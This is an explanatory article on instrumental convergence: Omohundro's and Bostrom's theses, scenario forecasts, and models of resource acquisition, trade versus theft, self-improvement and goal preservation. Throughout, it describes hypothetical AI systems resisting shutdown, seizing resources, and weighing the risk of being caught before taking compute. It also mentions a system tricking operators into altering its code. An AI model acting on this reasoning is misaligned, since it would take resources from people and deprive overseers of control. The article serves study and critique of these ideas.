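# Instrumental drives of goal-directed AI in theory and in forecasting scenarios

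## Goals, drives and scenario forecasts

An instrumental drive is a goal-directed AI system's tendency to seek something because it helps achieve another goal. Commonly proposed examples are drives for computing power and other resources, continued operation, greater ability, and protection against changes to the system's goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show such tendencies unless their builders counteracted them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that systems with very different goals would tend to seek many of the same things as means to those goals, and gave this idea its usual name, instrumental convergence.

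The idea matters mainly because it implies that AI systems could resist human control. A system that does its task better by staying switched on has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it that aim. Many forecasts of advanced AI rely on this reasoning, including AI 2027, a 2025 story about an AI company that loses control of its systems.

### From thermostats to language-model agents

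Optimisation means selecting, from a set of options, those that score well on some measure. A system is goal-directed to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it selects actions for their effect on some outcome. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put a number on this. Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The score is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming the mouse is after the cheese (and allowing for some sloppiness) over guessing by coin flip:

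0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

On one measure of goal-directedness, a mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that wanders at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure tracks how unlikely the result is to be an accident. Goal-directedness measured this way comes in degrees, and the score does not depend on whether the mouse, or a machine in its place, feels anything.

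A thermostat is near the bottom of the scale of goal-directedness. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) take this example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A thermostat can be described as a device that turns on the heating when the room is too cold, or as an agent that tries to keep the room near a set temperature. The two descriptions are about equally simple, so attributing a goal to the thermostat helps the observer very little. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes a different test, which is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects on the world. A thermostat on its own seems to fail this test, because if it were wired to a cooler instead of a heater, it would keep switching the cooler on as the room got colder.

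A strong game-playing program, by contrast, is easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism. A mechanical description of the network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking numbers. The assumption that it plays to win is short and predicts a lot, and Orseau and colleagues point out that this holds even when the network reacts to the board without searching ahead. An ordinary chess program is goal-directed in the same way, but only within the game. It chooses among legal moves and cannot represent or affect the plug in the wall. Omohundro's running example, a "chess robot", is much more capable and can act in the physical world and predict how being unplugged would affect its results.

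A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The algorithm is optimising, and the trained agent may also select its actions for some outcome, though not necessarily the one its developers intended. A system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers intended.

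Language models are not especially goal-directed on their own. Tarsney (2025) describes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* how developers turn a model into an agent by embedding it in a larger system. A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model writes a plan, and software carries it out and returns the results so that the model can revise the plan. On a long task, such as tracing a bug through a large codebase, the agent must choose many intermediate goals that nobody specified.

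Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is that the same behaviour can fit goals of different granularity. Behaviour that fits the goal of eating this piece of cheese may equally fit the goal of eating any cheese, or of staving off hunger, so the observer has to choose a description. The choice hardly matters for everyday prediction, but it matters a good deal for the argument about drives. A system that pursues its task within limits its developers would accept can behave exactly like one that pursues the task by any means, until those limits get in the way of the task. Predicting a system's behaviour well under ordinary conditions therefore doesn't establish what it will do when the task and the limits conflict, which is the case people most want to know about.

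### Final goals, instrumental goals and drives

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrated this difference in a small maze in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. An agent based on OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

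The result shows that a model can keep pursuing a means where it has no use. It does not establish that the model had come to value keys, because the prompt explained what keys and doors were for, and the model may have inferred from this that the key mattered. If training leads a system to pursue for its own sake something that was first useful as a means, the tendency is an intrinsic drive, and an argument that the means no longer helps would probably not remove it.

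In a paper published in conference proceedings in February 2008, Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The definition implies no urge or feeling. Designers could still counteract a drive, so a well-behaved system does not refute him. In a talk the following month, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he clarified that his claim covered any system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whatever the goal and whether engineers built it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

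Bostrom's 2012 list overlaps heavily with Omohundro's, though the two categorize the drives differently. In the table, a utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

| Omohundro, 2008 | Bostrom, 2012 |
|---|---|
| Modelling and improving itself | Cognitive enhancement |
| Stating its goals as a utility function and acting as a rational economic agent | No separate entry; gains in rationality come under cognitive enhancement |
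| Protecting its utility function from modification, and its measurement of utility from corruption | Goal-content integrity (keeping its present final goals) |
| Self-protection | Self-preservation |
| Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition |
| Using resources efficiently | Technological perfection (better ways of turning inputs into valued outputs) |

Bostrom had reservations about the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower might resist. He observed that nobody speaks of a human drive to file tax returns, although filing them helps people avoid trouble that would interfere with most of their other aims. Omohundro moved closer to Bostrom's vocabulary in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where he described the drives as instrumental subgoals that appear in a wide variety of systems and grouped them into self-protection, resource acquisition,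 efficiency and self-improvement.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. From this he infers that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The inference holds only if an agent can recognise what is useful and is disposed to act on it, which is why Bostrom expects the thesis to apply better as intelligence rises. The benefit of pursuing something must also outweigh the effort and drawbacks. He allows that an agent without an easy way to gather resources may do better to leave them alone, and that one with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own.

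Much of the dispute is about how strong a version of the thesis the evidence supports. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews the leading defences and finds that none establishes a version strong enough to justify fears of AI systems seeking power over humanity. Tarsney is more sympathetic. Power, in the informal sense of being able to bring about a wide range of outcomes, covers most of the items on both lists, and he concludes that there is some truth in calling it a convergent instrumental goal. But without knowing something about an agent's final goals, we often can't tell which of two options would give it more power, and the thesis yields no prediction in those cases.

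*AI prediction case study 5* points out that the drives ought to apply to humans too, yet people plainly do not maximise expected utility and do not often try to become more rational. Bostrom offers a possible explanation in *Nick Bostrom*, his chapter of Martin Ford's interview book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), where he calls humans a mess, with no particular goal from which all their other objectives follow. If he is right, the thesis should fit an AI system better the less its motives resemble a person's. How orderly the motives of trained systems will be is an open question.

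### Orthogonality and the paperclip maximiser

Instrumental convergence is alarming mainly in combination with the orthogonality thesis, also from Bostrom. He claims that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. If greater intelligence instead reliably brought good final goals, a highly capable system would gather resources for purposes that people approve of, or would refuse to take power because it was averse to having it.

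Bostrom grants some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more serious objection comes from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. A sufficiently intelligent system might discover those facts, and anyone who fully grasped them might feel bound to act on them. Bostrom replies that a system could be superb at means-ends reasoning and still lack whatever further faculty such understanding requires. This reply works largely because he defines intelligence narrowly, but his definition is the relevant one, since means-ends skill makes a system effective. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, discusses moral realism as one of four challenges to the theory, along with self-referential contradictions, a challenge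 from physics and the messiness of human motivation.

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, and it doesn't establish how likely a particular system is to have a bad goal. Developers train systems towards the behaviour they want rather than picking goals at random, so the argument for danger needs another premise. Tarsney states this premise separately. It holds that instilling the intended goals is hard, or at least that developers will struggle to be confident they have succeeded before they deploy the system. Tarsney is unsure whether this will turn out to be true. Someone who rejects it could accept both of Bostrom's theses and still be fairly relaxed about AI.

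The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom wrote that it seemed "perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as it could. Such a system would resist attempts to alter that goal, and would convert first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Making paperclips is its final goal, while factories, raw materials and an unaltered goal are instrumental, and a system with a different final goal to maximise would have much the same use for them.

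Bostrom used the paperclip maximiser to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives, not as a prediction. He later told Ford that it was a "cartoon example" standing in for a wider class of failures, in which almost any other goal could replace paperclips. He does hold a more general claim, which he stated in an interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014): most final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to the destruction of humanity if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. This is a strong conditional forecast, and it does not depend on anyone building a paperclip maximiser.

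### Scenario forecasts

A scenario forecast is a dated, concrete story of one possible future, which readers can judge for plausibility at the time or for accuracy afterwards. Forecasters have to say who trains the system, what access it gets, what it does with that access and why nobody stops it in time. The argument for instrumental convergence includes no specific year, company or sequence of events, so a critic has to find a false premise or a faulty inference. Any detail of a scenario can be wrong even if the underlying argument is sound, and the details can be right even if the argument is flawed.

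Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to happen as told, because that detail must also come true. A story with twenty steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, has about a 12% chance of happening as told (0.9^20). Scenario writers can accept this, because they usually want to defend the broader claim that something of the same general kind is likely. That claim needs its own probability estimate, which the story does not provide. On timing, Bostrom recommended spreading probability over a wide range of dates instead of fixing on a particular year, which is nearly the opposite of what a dated story does.

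Still, the theory and the scenarios complement each other. Bostrom was explicit that convergent reasons let us predict what a superintelligence would seek, but not the specific actions it would take to get it. Scenario authors have to specify those actions, which sometimes exposes a weak point, such as a step that requires access no company would plausibly give the system. They also need a reason for an AI system to act against its makers. The theory of drives provides one that requires no malice and works for almost any final goal, so they can leave the system's exact goals vague and still say roughly how it will behave.

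Scenarios that borrow instrumental convergence from theory are easy to misread as evidence for it. If the AI system in a story gathers resources because its writers accept instrumental convergence, the story is not evidence for the idea, however realistic the rest is. Scenarios may also favour futures that make good stories. Bostrom described a "good-story bias" in novels and films, which need humanlike protagonists and enough time for a plot to unfold. He thought it far more likely that everyone would die suddenly, with nothing unusual happening beforehand, than that a few brave people would fight off a robot army. Forecasters care more about probability than screenwriters do, but they also need events that a reader can follow, and an AI system with one clear goal and a steady plan for gaining power is much easier to write about than one that behaves inconsistently.

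## Resource acquisition

A resource is anything a system can use to do more than it otherwise could. The main resources for an AI system are compute (processors and time on them), money, energy, matter, and access (passwords, permissions and network connections). Compute, money and access matter most for today's language-model agents, while energy and matter come up in arguments about far more capable systems.

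The argument that goal-directed systems will tend to gather resources has three premises: more resources help with most goals, a capable system can recognize this and act on it, and nothing in its goal counts against taking them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro states the argument as one conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources lead to better chess, the player should try to get more resources. The chess robot in his example needs computing power to run its algorithms, and with money it could buy chess books and hire tutors. Breaking into computers and robbing banks would therefore serve its goal.

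Omohundro also argues that a system that acquires a resource early can use it for longer and keep others from getting it first, so it has a reason to look for more before it runs short. He expects this search to extend into space, since most matter and energy lie beyond the Earth.

The first premise is close to a theorem if the resources are free. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state it in terms of plans. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to a system, let Π₂ be a larger set that contains all of them, and let V be the expected value of a plan by the system's own criterion. Then:

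best V available in Π₂ ≥ best V available in Π₁

Additional resources can't make a system's best plan worse, because the system can ignore the new plans they make possible. But this holds only if the old plans keep their value and gaining the new ones has no drawbacks. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke a response from their previous owners. Additional resources may also leave the best plan no better. For example, a program that already plays an endgame perfectly gains nothing from a second computer.

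The second premise assumes little, since a system that can plan a long software project can presumably work out that more computing time would help. The third premise is more doubtful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* offers a counterexample in its own author, who has plenty of use for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because the author also cares about the welfare of others and the rule of law. The chess robot has no such competing values, because Omohundro stipulated that it cares only about chess.

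### A model of an indifferent agent

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the argument mathematically, partly to answer people who expect a powerful AI system to leave humanity alone. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its actions use up, preserve or produce resources. The agent chooses the plan with the highest score, which is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

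The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all the region's possible states equally, so anything it does there is only a means to something else. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in a region that requires some resources but doesn't permanently use them up, and that yields new resources at some point. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them.

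The main theorem of "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. Let u be the best score the agent can get in all the other regions without drawing resources from this one. Suppose that a "cheap lunch" in this region would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u, without tying up anything the plan needs. Then every optimal plan includes at least one resource-producing action in the region, because the agent gets at most u plus some constant if it leaves the region alone and can get more than u plus the same constant if it uses it.

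A further theorem covers an agent that cares slightly about the region. If the region's best and worst states differ in value by Δu, the same conclusion holds whenever the plan elsewhere scores more than u + Δu.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and leaves a permanent X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, but weights each region differently.

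In a small example, the world has two regions of four bits each. Region A has weight 1 in the agent's score and starts as 0000. Region H has weight 0, and its inhabitants have arranged it as 0101. Without touching H, the agent can burn two of A's zeros and flip the other two, for a score of 2. Burning all of H lets it flip all four of A's zeros and score 4, so it burns H.

Making the agent care somewhat about H does not necessarily protect the people there. At a weight of 0.25 per bit, the state of H can change the agent's utility by at most 1. Since 4 is more than 2 + 1, the agent still burns the whole region. At a weight of 2, it stops burning H but turns it into 1111, which isn't what the inhabitants wanted.

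The theorems are weaker than the agent's behaviour in the toy world might suggest. They guarantee only that the agent takes at least one resource-producing action in the region, which could be a profitable trade with the inhabitants. In the toy world, the agent strips H bare because every bit is fuel, burning carries no risk, and there are enough zeros elsewhere to use up the energy. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do and maximises its score. The agent is outside the world it acts on, so nobody can damage it or unplug it except through special rules added by hand. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge most of this, and say that the model can't be used to predict when an agent with limited reasoning would start to behave this way. Tarsney objects that results based on such specific assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range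 of goals and situations.

The model is more useful for showing what someone must believe to expect AI systems to leave us alone. Either taking the resources of the human region would use up more resources than it yielded, or the system would care about that region enough, and in the right way, to leave it alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find the first implausible for a very capable system. Each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds around 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter.

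In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes the argument some people make that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because space holds far more energy. He calculates that a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect if it left a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault doesn't give strangers that amount just because he can afford to.

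This argument seems right but incomplete. With abundant resources elsewhere, an AI would give up little by sparing the Earth, but a system with no interest in the Earth has no reason to give up even that. If so little is required, though, a very slight concern for humanity could be enough, provided it were concern for what people actually want. Yudkowsky accepts that a system that cared about us could easily spare the resources to keep us alive, but he denies that anyone knows how to make it care.

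### How much an agent would take

Agents in the Bit Universe aren't punished for taking resources, and adding a risk of punishment changes the result a good deal. Suppose an agent has one task, and its chance of success with r units of compute is 1 − e^(−r/10). With 10, 20, 30 and 40 units, the chance is 63%, 86%, 95% and 98%. The agent starts with 10 units and can take more in steps of 10. Each step carries a 5% risk that somebody catches the agent, in which case it fails outright.

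The agent should take the next step only if its chance of success after the step, multiplied by its chance of not being caught, is higher than its current chance of success. The table compares the two at a 5% and a 30% risk of being caught.

| Units held | Chance of success if it stops | After one more step, 5% risk | After one more step, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 82% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 90% | 67% |
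| 30 | 95% | 93% | 69% |

The break-even risk is about 27% for the agent's first step, from 10 units to 20, about 9% for the second, from 20 to 30, and about 3% for the third. The agent therefore stops at 30 units if the risk is 5% and stays at 10 if the risk is 30%. Even modest security would stop this agent fairly early.

An agent whose goal is linear in resources values 20 units twice as much as 10. With the same 5% risk, another step is worthwhile as long as 0.95(r + 10) is greater than r, which holds for any r below 190. The agent continues to 190 units, where it is indifferent between stopping and taking another step. That takes 18 steps, and the chance of getting through all of them is about 40%. The agent accepts the roughly 60% chance of ending up with nothing because the plan's expected value is about 75 units and it began with 10. Even with a 30% risk, this agent takes two steps.

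The strength of the drive therefore depends on the shape of the goal and on what the agent must give up to acquire more resources. Both agents benefit from more compute, so we can't predict which of them will stop at 30 units just from the fact that resources are useful. Tarsney proves a similar general result. An agent that maximises expected utility will accept a sufficiently small risk to obtain a resource that improves its prospects whatever it wants.

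He also distinguishes agents that are "easy to please", for which most outcomes are nearly as good as possible, from agents that are "hard to please", for which most outcomes are nearly worthless. Easy-to-please agents mainly need protection against a few disasters, while hard-to-please agents need the means to bring about rare successes.

### Bounded goals, satisficing and deadlines

Giving AI systems goals that they can finish, though an obvious remedy, doesn't by itself remove their reason to acquire more resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a system set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without this happening, but this is weak evidence about Minsky's case, which concerned a system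 able to take over the planet's resources.

The first agent in the compute example also has a bounded goal, since its chance of success cannot exceed 100%. But if compute were free and safe to take, the agent would always have a reason to take more, because each additional unit would make success slightly more likely. Similarly, an agent that must make exactly 100 paperclips can use more resources to recount them, and then to check the instrument it counted with.

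These gains shrink very fast, though. Going from 90 units to 100 raises the chance of success by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so a tiny drawback is enough to stop the agent from acquiring more. Its designers could create one by deducting 0.1 percentage points from its score for every unit it used. The agent would then stop at 50 units even if acquiring more carried no risk, provided the deduction also covered whatever its copies and helpers used.

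Yudkowsky doubts that training would produce a neatly bounded goal. He expects a goal with perhaps a hundred parts, at least one of which could always be satisfied slightly better with a little more energy. If the agent in the compute example also values each unit of compute a thousandth as much as success in its task, it still stops at 30 units when each step carries a 5% risk. At a 0.5% risk, it continues to 990 units, rather than stopping at 50 as it would without the added value. So a small unbounded part of a goal can make an agent acquire far more, but mainly if the agent can acquire resources while risking or giving up very little. That describes a superintelligence better than it describes an agent working inside a company's network.

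Another proposal is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956. A satisficing agent carries out any plan that passes some threshold, rather than looking for the best one. Suppose the agent in the example accepts any plan with at least an 80% overall chance of success, counting the 5% risk at each step. Plans that stop at 20, 30, 40 or 50 units all pass, so a satisficer could take either fewer or more resources than a maximiser would.

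Benson-Tilsen and Soares, as well as Yudkowsky, raise a worse possibility, that a satisficer might build a powerful maximiser and hand it the task, since that plan also passes the threshold. Satisficing therefore doesn't rule out extreme plans, which is a serious defect in a safety guarantee. But a satisficer wouldn't necessarily choose such a plan, since plenty of modest ones pass too. The choice would depend largely on which plans the system considered first, and designing a new AI system is rarely the first option considered when a simpler method would do.

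Yudkowsky also argues on commercial grounds that a company that built an easygoing system would find it less profitable than a more tenacious one and would replace it. The argument clearly has some merit, because customers pay for agents that keep going when a task gets hard. But customers don't want an agent that exposes them to lawsuits by stealing computing time, so the market also rewards agents that keep their persistence within limits.

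Deadlines also limit acquisition by ruling out projects whose benefits would come too late. A system whose task ends on Friday has no use for a solar farm that would take two years to generate the energy used to build it. But a deadline can create a need for resources. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one machine, the agent has 24 hours, and the work divides evenly among machines. With one machine, the agent will fail. If it acquires four more within two hours, it will finish in under 22 hours. A deadline therefore makes an agent less likely to start large, slow projects and more likely to quickly acquire nearby resources.

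### Trade or seizure

How a system acquires resources matters to their owners at least as much as how much it takes. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as possible methods. The resource argument gives no reason to prefer any of these, and a system that cares only about its goal will use whichever requires the fewest resources. Waser and Hall, two earlier critics of the theory, expected capable systems to cooperate for this reason.

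Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models the choice between trade and theft as a game. A superintelligent AI system that places no value on human welfare needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The system moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, the humans either accept the loss or pay to retake the zinc and punish the system by fining it, capping its electricity and compute, or cutting its internet access. The system prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. The humans will punish a theft if doing so costs them less than losing the zinc, and a system that foresees this will buy.

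The threat of punishment can deter an AI system from theft even if punishment isn't certain. Suppose unpunished theft is worth 10 to the system, trade is worth 6, and punished theft is worth −20. The system then does better to trade once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/30, or about 13%.

Thompson then weakens the human side in stages:

- If the system is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival, so it has a reason to limit what it takes.
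- If people have nowhere to go, a patient system still has a reason to leave them enough to stay productive, as a far-sighted autocrat taxes subjects without ruining them.
- If the system has no long-term stake in humanity, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. It can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it has to pay for them in advance.

He concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can't impose credible sanctions, that they can't leave, and that the system is short-sighted. If he is right, a deadline that makes a system care only about the next week gives it less reason to start a vast project, but also less reason to leave anyone able to trade after that.

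Yudkowsky's objection to arguments from trade concerns comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hotdogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

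The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep their land. It compares trade with no trade, and leaves out the option in which Freedonia takes Sylvania's fields. Yudkowsky observes that horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but it wasn't always worth the hay to keep them alive.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares take a position between the two. In their model the agent trades as long as trade yields more than force, which they think is reasonable to expect while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Beyond that point, Thompson's case for restraint depends on human output being worth more to the system than what it could make from the same land and sunlight. Suppose that people living on a hectare produce goods worth 5 a year to the system, but it could get 50 a year by clearing the hectare and covering it with solar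 panels. A patient system then has more reason to clear the hectare, because it has more years in which to collect the difference.

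## Self-improvement and goal preservation

A system can achieve more by acquiring resources such as land or processors, or by improving itself so that it reasons more accurately or runs faster on the same hardware. Like other resources, greater ability helps with most goals, and it makes money, compute and access easier to obtain. But the drive to self-improve can conflict with the drive to protect present goals, because a system that rewrites itself may end up with a different goal.

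An AI system can improve itself by changing its own code, tools or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It can also build a more capable successor, a separate system that may replace it or run alongside it. Nearly all progress in AI so far has come from developers, who retrain a system or release a better model in its place.

The theory of drives concerns cases in which an AI system has its own reason to improve itself. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, gives the usual definition of self-improvement, in which AI systems redesign themselves to get more out of their resources in the service of their expected utility. Improvement by developers need not involve the system's goals, since developers can retrain a spam filter as readily as a planning agent.

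### From Good's intelligence explosion to Omohundro's drive

The idea that machines could design better machines is older than the theory of drives. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

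The speed of self-improvement depends on how much harder each new machine is to design. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design a successor that is twice as good at designing machines, and each later machine achieves the same doubling. If every design is equally hard, the next generations take 6 months, 3 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 24 months. Physical limits would stop it before then, but progress would still accelerate dramatically. If each design is twice as hard as the one before, every generation takes 12 months, and ability doubles once a year. If each is three times as hard, the generations take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

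Good's argument doesn't establish which of these would happen, and the design problem probably gets harder. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, considers the current acceleration very dangerous, but points out that researchers find the easiest ideas first and that all their experiments share the same limited computing power.

Another gap in Good's argument is that he assumed a machine able to design a better one would do so. It would do so only if somebody asked it to or it had a reason of its own.

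Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a system that can alter its own software or hardware has a reason to look for improvements, and to study itself in order to find them. Many alterations would do harm, but some would help the system achieve its goals for the rest of its existence, so their benefits could be very large.

Omohundro doubted that locking a system out of its own code would stop it from improving itself. The system might break the lock, or trick a human operator into making the change. Designers could instead give it an aversion to altering its own code, but it could get much the same result by building an improved version of itself, or by putting the better algorithms into an outside assistant and consulting that.

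Self-improvement takes time that the system could have spent on its task. Suppose a system can spend 10 hours rewriting its code and then work 50% faster. It would finish a 300-hour job in 210 hours, but a 12-hour job would take 18. The rewrite saves time only if the job would otherwise take more than 30 hours. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no use for a better mind, because getting one would delay the milk. The drive to self-improve should therefore be much stronger in systems with long or open-ended goals than in systems that handle one short task at a time.

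### The successor problem

A system that builds a successor has much the same problem as its own developers had. It must make the new system more capable without giving it the wrong goal. If the successor ends up with the wrong goal, the original system has created a powerful competitor. A system that rewrites itself runs the same risk, since the rewritten version will act on whatever goal it ends up with.

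How much risk a system should accept depends on what it stands to gain. Let the value of staying as it is be 1, judged by its present goal. Let G be the value of improving if the goal survives, L the value if the goal changes, and p the chance that it survives. Improving is the better choice if:

pG + (1 − p)L > 1, which means p > (1 − L)/(G − L)

| Value if the goal survives (G) | Value if the goal changes (L) | Chance of survival needed |
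|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 (the altered system is useless to the old goal) | 10% |
| 10 | −10 (the altered system works against it) | 55% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 67% |
| 1.5 | −10 | 96% |

A system that could make itself ten times as effective should take the risk even if it will probably lose its goal, as long as a system with a changed goal would be useless rather than harmful. If the gain is modest and a system with a changed goal would do harm, it should wait until it is nearly certain that its goal will survive.

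However, a system may not have the option of staying the same, because AI companies often replace their models. A system that expects to be replaced has less to lose by taking a risk on a successor of its own. If holding back is worth 0.1 instead of 1, the 10% in the table falls to 1%.

Good's intelligence explosion involves many improvements in a row, which makes the original goal harder to preserve. If each rewrite has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. At 99.9% per rewrite, the chance is about 90%.

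A system that required complete certainty before changing itself would face a logical obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) considers an agent that acts only if it can prove, within some formal system of mathematics, that the action serves its goal. Before it builds a successor that works the same way, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this when both use the same formal system. If a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can already prove X, so a consistent system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The agent can approve only a successor that uses a weaker formal system, which can in turn approve only a weaker one. An agent that accepted strong evidence instead of proof, as human engineers do, would avoid the obstacle but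 would run some risk with every rewrite.

Omohundro treated a goal as an explicit utility function, which a system could in principle copy unchanged into its successor. Language models have no separate component that holds their goals. Training shapes their abilities and whatever goals they have together, in the same weights. A model that became misaligned because its developers couldn't instil goals precisely would have the same difficulty if it used their methods on a successor. The legal scholar Peter Salib argued in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that capable systems might hold back from improving themselves for this kind of reason.

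An AI might put off improving itself to avoid changing its goal. This is a reason to doubt that a rapid intelligence explosion will occur, but it's easy to overstate. A model can write itself better tools or run more copies of itself without changing its weights, so it can gain a good deal of ability at little risk to its goal. And a system that learned how to preserve its goal while modifying itself would no longer have this reason to wait, whether or not humans had learned how to align AI with their own goals.

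Designers of lasting safeguards face a version of the same problem. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes a structural rule to keep a system from treating its own continuation as a reason for anything. Its central open problem, which other proposals of this kind share, is whether such a rule could remain stable while the system repeatedly improved itself.

### Would a goal-directed system keep its goal?

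All of this assumes that a system judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to that goal. The argument doesn't cover instrumental goals, which a sensible agent revises whenever it learns that something else would work better.

Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its utility function so that it enjoys burning them. By the agent's original values, this is worse than being destroyed, because the altered agent will actively get rid of books.

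In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that the reasoning for goal preservation fails. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies on means-rationality because it is supposed to apply to agents with any final goal, however strange. They argue that an agent that drops its goal does not thereby fail to take a means required by any goal it has.

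In a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on LessWrong, an online forum, a critic simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, but not on the second, when she has lost it. There seems to be no day on which she has a goal and neglects the means to it.

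The objection is stronger than it may look, because some of the intuitive appeal of goal preservation comes from people's moral and self-interested reasons for keeping their goals. Gandhi would presumably have refused a drug that made him want to kill people, but he had a moral reason to refuse, because he thought killing was wrong. Other people have a self-interested reason to keep a goal, because they would be less happy without it. Southan points out that the thesis is meant to cover agents that have no moral beliefs and no well-being, so its defenders can't rely on either kind of reason.

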